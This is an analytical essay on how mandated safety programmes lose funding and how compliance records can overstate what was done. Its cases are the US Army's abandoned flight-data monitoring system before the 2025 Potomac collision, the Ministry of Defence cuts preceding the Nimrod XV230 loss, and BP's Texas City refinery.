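# Whether mandated safety programmes survive budget pressure, and whether compliance with them is recorded accurately

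## How a safety mandate turns into money, work and records

A safety mandate is a binding order from a law, a regulator or a higher command to run a specified safety programme. The programme might involve inspecting a pipeline, recording how pilots fly or counting surgical instruments before closing a wound. An organisation's voluntary promise to do the same is a commitment, which outsiders usually cannot enforce. Mandates often come without funding, and the people who issue them are rarely the ones who find the money, do the work or record that it was done.

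### The five stages

A mandate passes through five stages: order, budget, implementation, record and check.

A safety mandate sets what must exist and by when, and this step alone can take years. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, to write a rule on how airlines manage safety. The FAA issued it in 2015, and PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, had its first approved system for managing safety that December. These dates come from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the January 2025 collision of a PSA jet and an Army helicopter near Washington.

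At the budget stage, someone with authority over money decides whether to fund the programme and for how long. Implementation turns that money into equipment on site, trained people and hours in the working week. Organisational research summarised by the NTSB suggests that a new policy or procedure seldom lasts unless authority, resources, workload and competing priorities change along with it. The people who run the programme, or an office above them, then record what has been done. Finally, someone may check the record by auditing documents, visiting the site or doing a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of something already on record.

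Different people hold the decision at each stage, and the pattern varies with the kind of organisation.

| Stage | Armed service | Price-regulated utility | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Defence ministry or service headquarters states a requirement | Legislature or safety regulator | Legislature or regulator |
| Budget | Budget staff rank it against other requirements; the legislature votes the money | Economic regulator decides what customers will pay for through rates; managers decide what to spend | Senior managers, in the annual budget |
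| Implementation | Procurement office buys and fields equipment; unit commanders supply people and time | Field managers and contractors | Site managers |
| Record | Unit safety officers | Compliance staff | Site managers or compliance staff |
| Check | Higher headquarters, inspectors, auditors | Either regulator, or outside auditors | Internal audit, regulator's inspectors, insurers |

In an armed service, a valid requirement can go years without a budget line, and the equipment may not reach a unit until years after the line is created. A utility's economic regulator can let it collect money from customers for tree-trimming or pipe replacement, but unless the regulator also tracks the spending or attaches conditions, the utility may be able to spend the money on something else. In an ordinary company, no outside body decides the funding, and the safety programme draws on the same annual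 budget as sales, repairs and wages.

### Unfunded mandates

An unfunded mandate is a requirement that comes without money of its own, so it competes with other work for the budget. The term comes from American federalism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021), the federal government had traditionally offered states and cities voluntary grants for work it wanted done. Advocates for states and cities argued that it relied increasingly on compulsion, backed by penalties, in the 1970s and 1980s. Business groups then applied the term to the cost of regulation for private firms.

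The 1995 Act that came out of this campaign mostly requires information about costs. The Congressional Budget Office has to estimate the cost of proposed mandates above a threshold. In 2021 the threshold was $85 million a year for mandates on other governments and $170 million for those on the private sector. Either house may decline to consider a bill that puts large unfunded costs on states and localities, but the Act does not oblige Congress to pay. It also exempts whole classes of rules, including those on national security. The Congressional Research Service describes disputes over the definition of a mandate, in particular which duties are truly compulsory, that seem to be disputes about whose costs Congress ought to control.

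The Act does not cover orders that one part of the federal government gives another, but these can be unfunded in the same sense. The NTSB reports that an Army official called a Pentagon order to analyse recorded flight data an "unfunded requirement".

An unfunded mandate can still be legitimate. Opponents of the 1995 Act argued that mandates may be necessary where voluntary action has failed. A law that makes a chemical company pay for its own relief valves is an unfunded mandate on the definition above, and few people would want taxpayers to pay for the valves instead. The term describes a programme's position in the budget, where its funding has to be secured again each year.

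### Why safety spending is easy to cut

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason set out why safety often loses to production when resources are limited. Senior executives divide money, equipment, people and time between the two. The goals are compatible over the long run, but in the short run each can take resources from the other, and Reason expected production to win most of these conflicts. Money spent on production has a fairly certain return, but the return on safety spending is uncertain, at least in the short term, because chance plays a large part in accidents. Production figures also arrive quickly and are hard to misread, whereas news about safety is intermittent, mostly bad and often misleading, and may get executives' attention only after a major accident or a run of smaller ones.

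Success makes matters worse, because the result of a good programme is accidents that don't happen. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason borrows Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event" and adds that people tend to take non-events for granted.

When accidents are rare, experience is unlikely to show a manager whether cancelling a safety programme was a mistake. Suppose a programme costs $1 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $500 million accident, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. On average it prevents $1.25 million of loss a year, which is more than it costs. A manager who cancels it and stays in the job for four years saves $4 million and has a 98% chance of seeing no accident in that time. Keeping the programme would have raised that chance to 99%.

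Cutting maintenance can look like an improvement at first. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, built a simulation model from more than a dozen case studies of firms in industries such as oil, chemicals, cars and semiconductors. In the model, maintenance and improvement work build up the capability of a process, and wear reduces it. Skipping maintenance frees hours for production at once, while capability falls only later, so output rises before it falls. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period". By the time breakdowns multiply, the plant is behind its targets, there is even less time for maintenance, and managers cut it again.

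They also found that managers tend to misjudge the gain from pressure. In their worked illustration, managers press for six more hours of production per worker per week and get them. Two of those hours come from changes such as shorter breaks, and four come from skipping maintenance, training and improvement work. Managers who cannot see what is being skipped credit the pressure with three times its real effect and apply more of it next time. Workers have reason to hide the shortcuts, so budget pressure can make records less accurate as well as harm the work itself.

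Repenning and Sterman studied productivity and quality, but extending their model to accidents seems reasonable. If anything, the trap they describe should be harder to escape. A neglected machine usually starts to fail within months or a few years, whereas a neglected defence against a rare accident may go untested for longer than anyone stays in the job.

### The argument that safety pays

A major accident can wreck a plant, stop its sales for months, bring lawsuits and occasionally put the company out of business. Arguably, a firm that understands this should protect its safety budget without being told to, and mandates would then mainly affect careless firms. A white paper from NHS England (2015) supports this view, urging organisations to see investment in safety as investment in productivity. Much prevention also happens without a disaster to prompt it. *Safety III* (2026), a paper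 on the systems approach to safety, notes that hospitals set up infection control without waiting for a crisis, and argues that prevention has always been the main emphasis of safety work.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, grants part of this in *For whom does safety pay?*. He argues that safety may well pay in the abstract, but that this is irrelevant unless it pays for the people who make the decision, and all too often it does not. The manager in the invented example is in this position, because the savings come during the manager's four years and any accident would probably come during somebody else's. Hopkins's examples are the Zeebrugge ferry, the Bhopal chemical plant, the Piper Alpha oil platform and an Australian mine. Because all four were disasters, they show that the incentive can fail, but not how often it does.

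Each position is probably right about a different kind of hazard. Where injuries are frequent, people at a site see them every month, its insurer sets premiums to reflect them, and a manager who cuts prevention faces the consequences while still in the job. Rare catastrophes give no such feedback, so the case for having an outside body protect the safety budget is strongest for them. Measuring how often firms short of money let safety slip requires statistical studies of many firms.

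Elected officials face a similar incentive, though it may be weaker than they think. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters are more interested in paying for preparation than legislators have understood. Legislators typically think the public cares more about relief after a disaster than about preparation for it. If they are wrong, some cuts rest on a mistake about what voters will punish.

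### Reported and actual compliance

Reported compliance is the share of required safety work recorded as done, while actual compliance is the share that was done and works as required. The two can differ widely even when the records contain no false entries.

In another invented example, a law requires gas detection at 100 sites. Eighty of them get money for it, and 72 of those install detectors. At 54 sites, the detectors are switched on and calibrated, and staff respond when they sound, so actual compliance is 54%. But the only question about gas detection on head office's checklist is whether the site has a written policy. Ninety-five sites truthfully answer yes, so reported compliance is 95%.

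At least 41 sites have a policy but no working protection. A checklist question about money would have produced a figure of 80%, and one about equipment would have produced 72%. Reaching the 54% figure requires asking whether the equipment is in working use and having someone verify the answer. Even a small check would probably expose the gap. If an inspector tested the detectors at five randomly chosen sites, the chance of finding them in working order at all five would be about 4%.

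The error also affects the budget. A manager who asks for money to equip the remaining sites has to explain why a programme at 95% needs it, and anyone looking for savings can cite the same figure.

### Safety management systems

The usual modern remedy is to mandate a way of managing hazards in general, and not just particular equipment. A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and confirming that the controls work. The FAA's *Safety Management System* lists four components:

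- Safety policy sets the objectives and says who answers for them.
- Safety risk management identifies hazards, assesses them and chooses controls.
- Safety assurance monitors whether those controls work in practice.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

The rule in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, requires US airlines to have all four components in a form "appropriate to the size, scope, and complexity" of the organisation. This is sensible, because a small operator does not need as elaborate a system as a large carrier, but it leaves much to judgement. A policy is the cheapest component to produce and the easiest to inspect. Assurance costs more because it needs data, analysts and time, but through it the head office in the example could have learned about its 46 unprotected sites.

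The value of assurance depends heavily on what it measures. Activity measures count work, such as courses held, inspections completed and policies signed. Results measures track the hazard itself, such as how often a detector fails when someone releases test gas, or how often aircraft stray from their permitted altitude. Activity is attractive for a scorecard because it is easier to count and mostly within a manager's control, but a course can reach every employee without changing anything. Accident counts measure results, but they are a poor guide when accidents are rare. A manager with a 98% chance of four years without an accident learns little from having none. Near misses, failed tests and departures from safe limits, which fall between activity and accidents, tend to be more useful measures.

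Reason drew this as a set of feedback loops. The first reports accidents and lost-time injuries, and nearly every organisation has it. A second would audit unsafe acts, and two more would look for weaknesses in working conditions and in management, but he noted that organisations rarely have these last two. Reason also cites some evidence that such information matters. In a 1983 study by Kjellén of companies matched on other variables, an effective safety information system was second only to top management's concern with safety in distinguishing the safe companies from the unsafe ones.

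### What accident inquiries cannot show

Much of what is known about failed safety programmes comes from accident inquiries. Investigators can compel testimony and open files that nobody else sees, so their reports are often the most detailed evidence available. But the reports are a biased sample, because an inquiry begins when something has gone wrong and investigators work backwards from there.

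In *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents*, University of Bristol researchers report that the same organisational and cultural failures recurred across decades in the twelve major events they studied. They conclude that present methods of prevention are not sufficient, which may be right. But suppose, to invent a figure, that budget cuts had preceded nine of twelve disasters. If nine in twelve plants without a disaster had also cut their budgets, the figure would not suggest that cuts make disasters more likely. Reason recognised this problem in his own theory, which traces accidents to "latent failures", weaknesses that lie dormant in a system until something sets them off. He wrote that every system has some, and that the idea would be of little value if investigators could recognise them only after a particular accident.

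Cooke (2003) observes in *Learning from Incidents* that without an organised system for learning from incidents, the precursors of a disaster become visible only in hindsight. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, found that the parties before the Royal Commission on the explosion at Esso's Longford plant were quite selective about causes, and that self-interest, accident prevention and legal liability guided their choices. A finding that money was short may therefore be true but prominent because it supported one party's case.

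An inquiry can establish that a particular programme lacked money or that a particular record was wrong, and can often trace how it happened. To learn how common these problems are, researchers also have to examine organisations that had no accident, including those that cut their programmes.

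## Flight-data monitoring in the US Army, from order to accident

In October 2005 the Pentagon ordered every military department to start analysing the data that its aircraft record in flight. The Air Force did so and now analyses thousands of flights a month. The Army spent about $23 million developing a system and never fielded it. In January 2025 one of its helicopters collided with an airliner near Washington, and 67 people died. Because both services had the same order, their responses can be compared, which is rarely possible in accident inquiries, although two services make a very small sample.

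### What flight-data monitoring does

Investigators first used flight recorders to reconstruct crashes, and the early recorders tracked only six measurements. Airlines in Europe and Asia later began to review data from routine flights. This history comes from a January 2025 opinion piece in Flightfax, the Army's aviation safety newsletter. Staff at the US Army Combat Readiness Center (USACRC), which analyses the Army's accidents, wrote the piece, and the same issue included USACRC's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment*.

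The military calls its version of flight-data monitoring military flight operations quality assurance (MFOQA). *Aviation Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Programs (AHIRAPs)* (2017), Department of Defense Instruction 6055.19, lays out the steps. A unit downloads data from its flight recorders often enough to lose little when the recorders fill up. Analysts establish how crews normally fly, then look for departures from the norm and for precursors of accidents. A "gatekeeper" is allowed to know which crew was flying and can ask them what happened, but keeps their names out of the results. Staff in operations, training, maintenance, safety and engineering receive the trends and might change a procedure or a training course in response. They then use later data to check whether the change worked.

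If pilots misread a chart and fly a route 100 feet too high, they won't report it, because they think they are at the right height. An inspector who reads their training files won't find the error either, but recorded altitudes could reveal it after a few dozen flights.

Instruction 6055.19 covers two more programmes. In protected reporting, crews describe hazards and their own errors, and staff remove the names before passing the reports on for action. In observed-flight audits, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights and notes threats to the flight, the crew's errors and how the crew dealt with both. A recorder can show that a helicopter was too high, but usually only a pilot or an observer can explain why.

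Commanders may not use data from any of the three to downgrade a pilot's qualification or to punish anyone, unless it points to intentional disregard for safety or a deliberate false statement. The USACRC writers stress this protection because pilots may worry about "big brother". But in one of their own examples, a 1990s unit that flew mostly at night, senior pilots reviewed the crews' video recordings, and crews who had strayed from their briefed mission could expect trouble. The writers believe that this influenced how people flew. It probably did, but through fear of the reviewer, which the MFOQA rules try to remove.

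### The orders of 2005 and 2017

Two under secretaries of defense, one responsible for acquisition and the other for personnel, issued the 2005 memorandum. Instruction 6055.19 replaced it in April 2017. The instruction provides no money and instead requires the head of each service to plan and budget for "sufficient resources to effectively implement" the programmes. It sets no completion date and does not require the services to report what share of their aircraft they monitor. An under secretary oversees implementation, but without a date or a figure it is hard to see when a service would officially be late.

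A service can exempt an aircraft type from MFOQA if a cost-benefit analysis shows that monitoring it would not be cost-effective. This seems reasonable for, say, an old model that will retire in three years. But the service does the analysis itself, and its head, who would otherwise have to find the money, makes the decision. The instruction does not require anyone outside the service to approve the result. Still, the exemption applies to particular aircraft and requires an analysis, so a service could not properly use it to drop the whole programme without doing one. It also does not cover protected reporting.

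The three programmes are not equally compulsory. Services must implement MFOQA unless they exempt an aircraft, and they must set up protected reporting. For observed-flight audits, the Department of Defense tells them only to "consider establishing procedures". In another clause, the department tells service heads to establish the programmes in general, so it is arguable whether the audits are compulsory, but it is probably too strong to say that the department required all three.

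### The money for ADEC

The Army's answer to the 2005 memorandum was the Aviation Data Exploitation Capability (ADEC), a software system for aviation units. According to its schedules, development started in 2011, more than five years after the order. The US Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), part of an annual series that explains research and development requests, described a very broad system that would support maintenance, operations, safety and training, and replace separate systems that made staff enter the same data twice. The description in the 2017 edition no longer included maintenance, but ADEC still combined flight scheduling, risk management, mission approval and flight-data analysis.

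The sums below are research and development money only. A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Money for ADEC | Work planned or reported | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Share of an $11.9 million increase, split with an electronic maintenance system | Design, development and testing | 2011 |
| 2016 | $1.737 million | Development and testing of version 2.0 | 2017 |
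| 2017 | $1.909 million planned, $4.934 million in the next edition | Completion of development and operational testing | 2017, 2018 |
| 2018 | None requested, $0.018 million in the 2019 edition | Deployment decision due in the second quarter | 2018, 2019 |
| 2019 | None | None | 2018, 2019 |
| 2020 | None requested | None | 2019 |

The separate cost lines in the 2018 edition add up to $23.17 million through fiscal 2017, a small sum for Army avionics. In 2017 alone the Army spent $49.2 million, about ten times ADEC's share, on sensors that help helicopter crews land in blowing dust. Those sensors also prevent accidents, so the Army was willing to pay for some kinds of safety. A sensor that also helps in combat is probably easier to defend in a budget meeting than software that analyses past flights.

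### Testing the account of the 2018 cut

According to the Flightfax piece, the Army "pulled funding in 2018 just prior to initial fielding". The piece gives no sum or reason. It carries a notice that its views are not Army policy, and its writers are not neutral, because they want the Army to adopt MFOQA. They also say the 2005 memorandum came from the Secretary of Defense, but it came from two under secretaries. Their account therefore needs support from another source.

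The magazine Army Aviation listed key test events for ADEC among the accomplishments of fiscal 2017. In slides presented that November, the Army's Aviation Systems Project Office reported more than 35,000 deliveries of equipment and software to units in the same year, none of them ADEC. The US Army then scheduled a "limited deployment decision" for the second quarter of 2018. A year later, the schedule in the 2019 edition showed technical work on ADEC ending in that same quarter, but omitted the deployment decision without explanation. ADEC had therefore been tested and come within weeks or months of a deployment decision before it stopped.

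The money withdrawn in 2018 is harder to trace in the budget exhibits. It can't have been research money, because in May 2017 the Army had requested no ADEC research funds for 2018. Development was due to finish in fiscal 2017, which may explain why. Money to install a finished system normally comes from a procurement budget. The exhibits list a related procurement line, for networks and mission planning, whose 2018 figure fell from $142.1 million in one edition to $132.4 million in the next. Part of that difference could have been money for fielding ADEC, but the exhibits don't break the line down by system.

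They also give no reason for ending ADEC. They show that Army headquarters moved $67.4 million out of the wider avionics budget for 2018 and $42.0 million for 2019 to pay for other programmes. The 2019 transfer does not appear to have ended ADEC, because nearly the whole reduction fell on the landing sensors, whose planned funding dropped from $58.8 million to $14.7 million. Avionics was under budget pressure at the time, and even the landing sensors, the better-funded safety project, lost money. But nothing ties ADEC's end to a particular transfer, and a technical failure or a change of plan would also fit the figures.

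The exhibits also contain no mention of a cost-benefit analysis that would have exempted the Army's aircraft from MFOQA. In 2019, the US Army was still describing ADEC in the future tense, as a capability it needed to implement the Pentagon's mandate. Anyone who read only that description, and not the funding table, would have thought the programme was still active.

### Accidents after the cut

For years after ADEC ended in 2018, the Army's accident figures gave no sign that ending it was a mistake. The rate of Class A flight accidents, the most serious category, had been falling since 2006, and in fiscal 2022 it reached a record low of 0.50 per 100,000 flight hours. An official could have cited that rate to defend the decision to drop the programme.

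The Class A flight accident rate then rose to 1.90 in fiscal 2024, the highest since 2007, with 15 accidents compared with four in 2022. USACRC found that the average pilot had about 300 fewer flight hours in 2023 than in 2013, which may partly explain the rise. After an Army-wide safety stand-up in April 2024, the rate for the rest of the year was 0.86, close to the average of the previous five years. The rate would probably have fallen somewhat after such a bad spell even if the Army had done nothing. These figures can't measure the value of MFOQA, because the Army had no such programme in the good years or the bad ones.

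The case for a real loss rests on five accidents involving Apache attack helicopters in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Each aircraft had swung to the right at high power and low speed, and the recorders showed that the crew never pushed the left pedal all the way down to counter it. The USACRC writers believe that routine analysis would have shown some pilots flying with the stability system already at its limit, and that a warning could have saved three aircraft. If they are right, the saving would probably have covered ADEC's whole research cost. But they are writing with hindsight, and an analyst in 2022 would have had to pick out this pattern from many others before anyone knew it mattered.

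Their other, stronger point is that the Army already collects flight data and analyses it for equipment faults, which they say cause fewer than a fifth of accidents. The Army therefore pays much of the cost of gathering the data anyway, but lacks the analysis of how crews fly.

### The Air Force

According to the same opinion piece, Air Force analysts review about 6.5 terabytes of data from 22,000 flights each month, using government-owned software. The programme covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, including helicopters. The analysts work at the major commands, the headquarters just below the top of the service, and alert lower levels when they find a problem.

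This makes it hard to argue that the 2005 order was impossible to carry out, or that helicopters were the obstacle. It is less clear why the Air Force succeeded. One plausible reason is that it analyses data centrally, whereas the Army wanted to give every aviation unit one system that would also schedule flights, approve missions and work without a network connection. The Army's flight-data analysis then had to wait until everything else was ready. Combining so many functions may have helped ADEC win funding, since more people stood to gain from it. The Air Force may also have had more money, or a senior officer who cared about the programme.

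The evidence on results is also weak. A count of flights analysed doesn't show what share of its flights the Air Force monitors, how many hazards the analysts found or whether anyone acted on them. And the count comes from people who were presenting the Air Force as a model.

### The brigade and the 94% score

On 29 January 2025 a UH-60L Black Hawk and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the helicopter's three crew died. The NTSB found that the helicopter's brigade had none of the three programmes in Instruction 6055.19. Yet an inspection in November 2024 had scored the safety management of the battalion under the brigade as 94% compliant.

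The three gaps probably have different explanations. A brigade could hardly have built its own flight-data system once the Army had stopped work on ADEC. Protected reporting needs much less equipment, so its absence is harder to attribute to the loss of ADEC. The Army has a Near Miss Reporting Tool, and USACRC publishes some of the entries, including one from a Black Hawk crew who passed a drone at an estimated 160 feet. It is unclear whether the tool protects users' identities and provides follow-up as the Pentagon requires. Omitting the audits may not have broken any rule, since services only have to consider them.

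The 94% score for a battalion in this brigade does not show what the checklist covered, how inspectors weighted the answers, or whether they examined the work or only the paperwork. The checklist may have left out the three programmes, like the invented gas-detection checklist that covered only a written policy, or it may have included them and counted them like any other item. In the second case, a unit could fail the most important programmes and still get a reassuring score. On an invented list of 50 equally weighted items, for example, a unit that failed only these three would score 94%.

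The inspectors were also scoring a battalion, whereas Instruction 6055.19 puts the duty to fund and establish the programmes on the head of the service, several levels higher. It would be unfair to mark a battalion down for lacking a system that the Army never supplied, so an inspector might reasonably have left it out of the score. But then the missing programme lowers no one's score unless somebody also inspects the headquarters that decided not to pay for it. On any of these accounts, 94% does not measure how well the Army was managing the risk of a collision, though the battalion may have done nearly all that its inspectors asked.

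### What the collision says about the missing programme

The NTSB report discusses eight safety issues. Most concern other matters, including the design of the helicopter routes near the airport, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the limits of collision-warning equipment, and controllers' workload. The eighth is weak risk management by both the FAA and the Army, including a lack of data sharing and safety analysis that might have identified the danger of a midair collision beforehand. Here the NTSB is criticising the Army for lacking a means of warning, which is a weaker claim than that flight-data monitoring would have prevented this collision.

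Flight-data monitoring could plausibly have made a difference. Another of the eight issues is that the FAA's guidance on helicopter route altitudes was unclear and inconsistent, and that operators misinterpreted it. Pilots who misunderstand a limit are unlikely to report exceeding it, so recorded data can catch errors of this kind that self-reporting tends to miss. The Black Hawk carried a flight recorder, but the Army may not have been able to download its data easily after every flight.

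For a working programme to prevent the accident, analysts would also have needed to compare altitudes with the limits on these routes and notice a pattern. Commanders would then have had to change how crews flew, or persuade the FAA to change the routes. Helicopter recorders show where the helicopter was but not how close an airliner came, so the Army would also have needed traffic data from the FAA to see the full danger. Each step seems achievable, but completing all of them before January 2025 was surely far from certain.

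The NTSB addressed eight of its 50 recommendations to the Army and another five to the Pentagon's policy board on federal aviation. The NTSB cannot enforce them. Any that cost money will have to win a place in the Army's budget, as ADEC once did.

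## How savings targets weaken a programme that is already running

The Army lost its flight-data system before any unit had used it. A safety programme that is already running can lose much of its capacity without anyone deciding to cancel it. When an organisation orders savings across the board, managers at every level look for posts and tasks they can do without, and the programme may lose some of those it relies on. This happened at Britain's Ministry of Defence between 1998 and 2006, and at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion there in 2005.

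### A 20% savings goal at the Ministry of Defence

In its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the British government cut the defence budget by 3% in real terms over three years and assumed that the ministry would save a further 3% of its operating costs in each of four years. The Defence Logistics Organisation (DLO), formed in 2000 to supply and maintain equipment for all three services, then set its own goal. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, told its 43,000 staff that they would cut the cost of their output by 20% by 2005 without lowering its quality. This history comes from *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, chapter 13 of the Nimrod Review (2009), in which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol aircraft.

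Cowan told the inquiry that the 20% figure was his own, and that it could have been 15% or 25%. He did not assess beforehand how the goal might affect safety. He argued that most of the changes were still unspecified at the start, and that managers would assess the risk of each one as it came up. That would be a sensible way to handle a few changes, but by mid-2002 the DLO had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Someone who assessed any one of them might have correctly found that it did little harm, but nobody had the job of assessing their combined effect.

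Cowan also called the goal "aspirational" and denied that it had led directly to any budget cut. Haddon-Cave rejected this, and the ministry's budgeting suggests that he was right. At the start of each financial year, the ministry assumed that every service would achieve its savings and deducted them from the budget in advance. A team that couldn't find genuine efficiencies to match the deduction had to cut some of its work.

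The DLO had achieved only 5.6% of the 20% savings target when Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger took over in September 2002. He told the inquiry that he had never seen a clear plan for reaching the target and had "no idea" whether anyone could. He still pushed for faster savings, and the DLO accepted a recommendation from the consultants McKinsey to cut its staff by 20 to 40%. Demands on the aircraft were also rising, because British forces were already in Afghanistan and invaded Iraq in March 2003. The DLO's business plan for 2003 listed 12 main risks, none of them about safety.

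### What happened to the airworthiness system

An aircraft is airworthy if its design, condition and maintenance make it safe to fly. In the 1990s the RAF's Chief Engineer was responsible for the airworthiness of every fleet. He held formal reviews at which the officers in charge of each aircraft type had to defend its airworthiness to him, and a former official recalled that anyone who came unprepared would "get skinned alive". Five officers worked full-time on audits. Haddon-Cave lists ten steps that weakened this system, and the table gives most of them.

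| Safeguard in the 1990s | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Chief Engineer of the RAF | The ministry abolished the post in 2000 |
| The Chief Engineer's reviews of each aircraft type | They stopped after the post went |
| Full airworthiness audits | They became rarer, and did not properly return until late 2005 |
| Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which could inspect any RAF station | It merged in 2002 into a joint centre that could not audit below command headquarters |
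| Airworthiness committee for fixed-wing aircraft, chaired by the Chief Engineer | The chair's rank fell in stages, and in 2004 members discussed whether the committee still had a purpose |
| In-house analysis of maintenance data | Staff cuts and a 2004 merger left teams less able to spot trends in defects |
| Strike Command's Role Office, which analysed incidents and audited stations | The RAF largely wound it down in about 2005 |
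| A two-star officer who supervised project leaders' airworthiness duties | The ministry removed this tier in April 2005 |

Several of these losses came from merging the staffs of the three services, which made some sense for forces that increasingly fought together. Others came from giving about 100 project teams more freedom to manage their own equipment, which meant removing layers of management above them. Some officials saw the audits as an imposition that added little, and dropping them saved money. Each step had a plausible reason, and hardly any were budget cuts in the ordinary sense. But many of the safeguards were separate checks on the same teams, so each loss made the remaining checks more important.

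Haddon-Cave admits that it is difficult to trace particular effects to any one step, but he has no doubt that together the steps undermined the system. He reached this judgement after hearing the witnesses and had no way to measure the damage. Money was also only part of the problem, since reorganisation could have confused the airworthiness arrangements even in a better-funded ministry. By January 2005 the ministry's own aviation safety centre was describing them as "a confusing and seemingly dysfunctional whole", because so many departments now wrote rules and gave advice.

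There is some direct evidence that a shortage of money stopped safety work. The DLO's safety report for 2003 said that some modifications that would have improved airworthiness had not gone ahead for lack of funds. It also said that no aircraft's airworthiness had suffered. Both statements could have been true at the time, since an aircraft can meet its minimum standard even when improvements to it are delayed.

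A few safeguards survived because someone defended them. The airworthiness committee continued after Group Captain George Baber, who led the team responsible for the Nimrod patrol aircraft, wrote that abolishing it would probably be "indefensible". Other officers held off a plan to abolish the post of head of engineering policy.

### The 1998 warning and the loss of XV230

The Nimrods were nearly 30 years old in 1998, and the RAF expected to retire the main version in 2006. In July 1998 a review team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported that the force was trying to maintain its past level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. The team warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and steady or growing demands. According to Haddon-Cave, the team's concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive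 comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

A ministry can reasonably ask for evidence, but before an accident, a warning about shrinking margins usually has to rest on the opinions of people doing the work. Analysing defect records could have provided better evidence, but the ministry later cut its capacity to do that. It also needed the old aircraft for longer than planned, because in 2003 it postponed their replacement to 2009, and later postponed it again to 2010.

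On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The fuel that burned most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, according to findings quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The danger predated the savings programme, and an extract from the Review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traces it to design flaws that manufacturers introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

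Haddon-Cave argues that the cuts weakened the people and checks that should have found the hazard, particularly during work on the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly. The cuts did not create the hazard itself. Baber's formal instructions in 2003 ran to 31 paragraphs, which heavily emphasised the change programme and put his responsibility for airworthiness last. His immediate superiors were in turn a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and he did not report to an engineer until 2005. Haddon-Cave concludes that these pressures were a significant cause of the loss, and that they partly explain but do not excuse the failures of Baber and his colleagues.

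That conclusion is weakened by the fact that all three design flaws were present throughout the 1990s, and the stronger system of that time, with the Chief Engineer's reviews and auditors, did not find them either. The later staff did have two chances that their predecessors lacked, because the safety case required a new search for hazards and a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. A better-supported team would probably have made better use of both, but it is hard to be confident that this would have saved XV230.

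### The argument that the damage began earlier

Former airworthiness staff object that Haddon-Cave began his account too late. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on one of their websites, claims that the direct airworthiness budget was cut by 28% three times in a row from 1991. If each cut was taken from the previous year's figure, about 37% of the original budget would have remained. The page argues that Cowan's 20% savings target had little or no effect on airworthiness by comparison. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the failures back further, to an RAF supply policy issued in January 1988. Another page, *Airworthiness delegation*, alleges that in December 1992 a senior officer threatened seven staff with dismissal if they kept complaining that the RAF was making savings at the expense of safety.

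These writers are defending people whom Haddon-Cave blamed, and the evidence for the 28% cuts comes largely from them. But other evidence also suggests that the pressure on resources started early. *Chinook Airworthiness Review Team (CHART)* quotes a 1992 letter in which the RAF's Director of Flight Safety warned that a lack of resources was unhealthy for the Chinook helicopter's future airworthiness. Haddon-Cave's own chapter describes a large gap between commitments and funding that built up after the Cold War, and reports that the RAF lost more than half of its flight safety staff after a 1996 reorganisation. The Nimrod review team also found overstretch in 1998, two years before the DLO existed.

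The critics are therefore probably right that the decline began before 1998. This spreads the blame more widely, and it means that the system already had little spare capacity when the ministry set the 20% goal. The evidence about the later years still stands, because the ministry did abolish the Chief Engineer's post and merge the inspectorate after 2000. If the claim about the 1988 policy is true, and senior officers knowingly ran down the airworthiness system to save money, then the early decline came from a bad decision as well as a gradual loss.

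### Texas City

Maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery fell throughout the 1990s, when Amoco owned it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues*. BP took over the refinery when the two companies merged in 1999, and BP's chief executive, John Browne, soon ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries. As at the ministry, the same percentage applied to equipment of very different ages and conditions, and much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair.

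EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* summarises the findings of U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators. The cuts reduced the number of operators, the training budget and the training staff, and left equipment in worse condition. Attempts to replace a 1950s blowdown drum, which released surplus liquid and vapour directly into the air, also failed because of cost. In late 2004, executives issued a "challenge" to cut the 2005 budget by 25%.

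On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower. Liquid overflowed into a drum, filled it and shot out of its stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that all the dead had been in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

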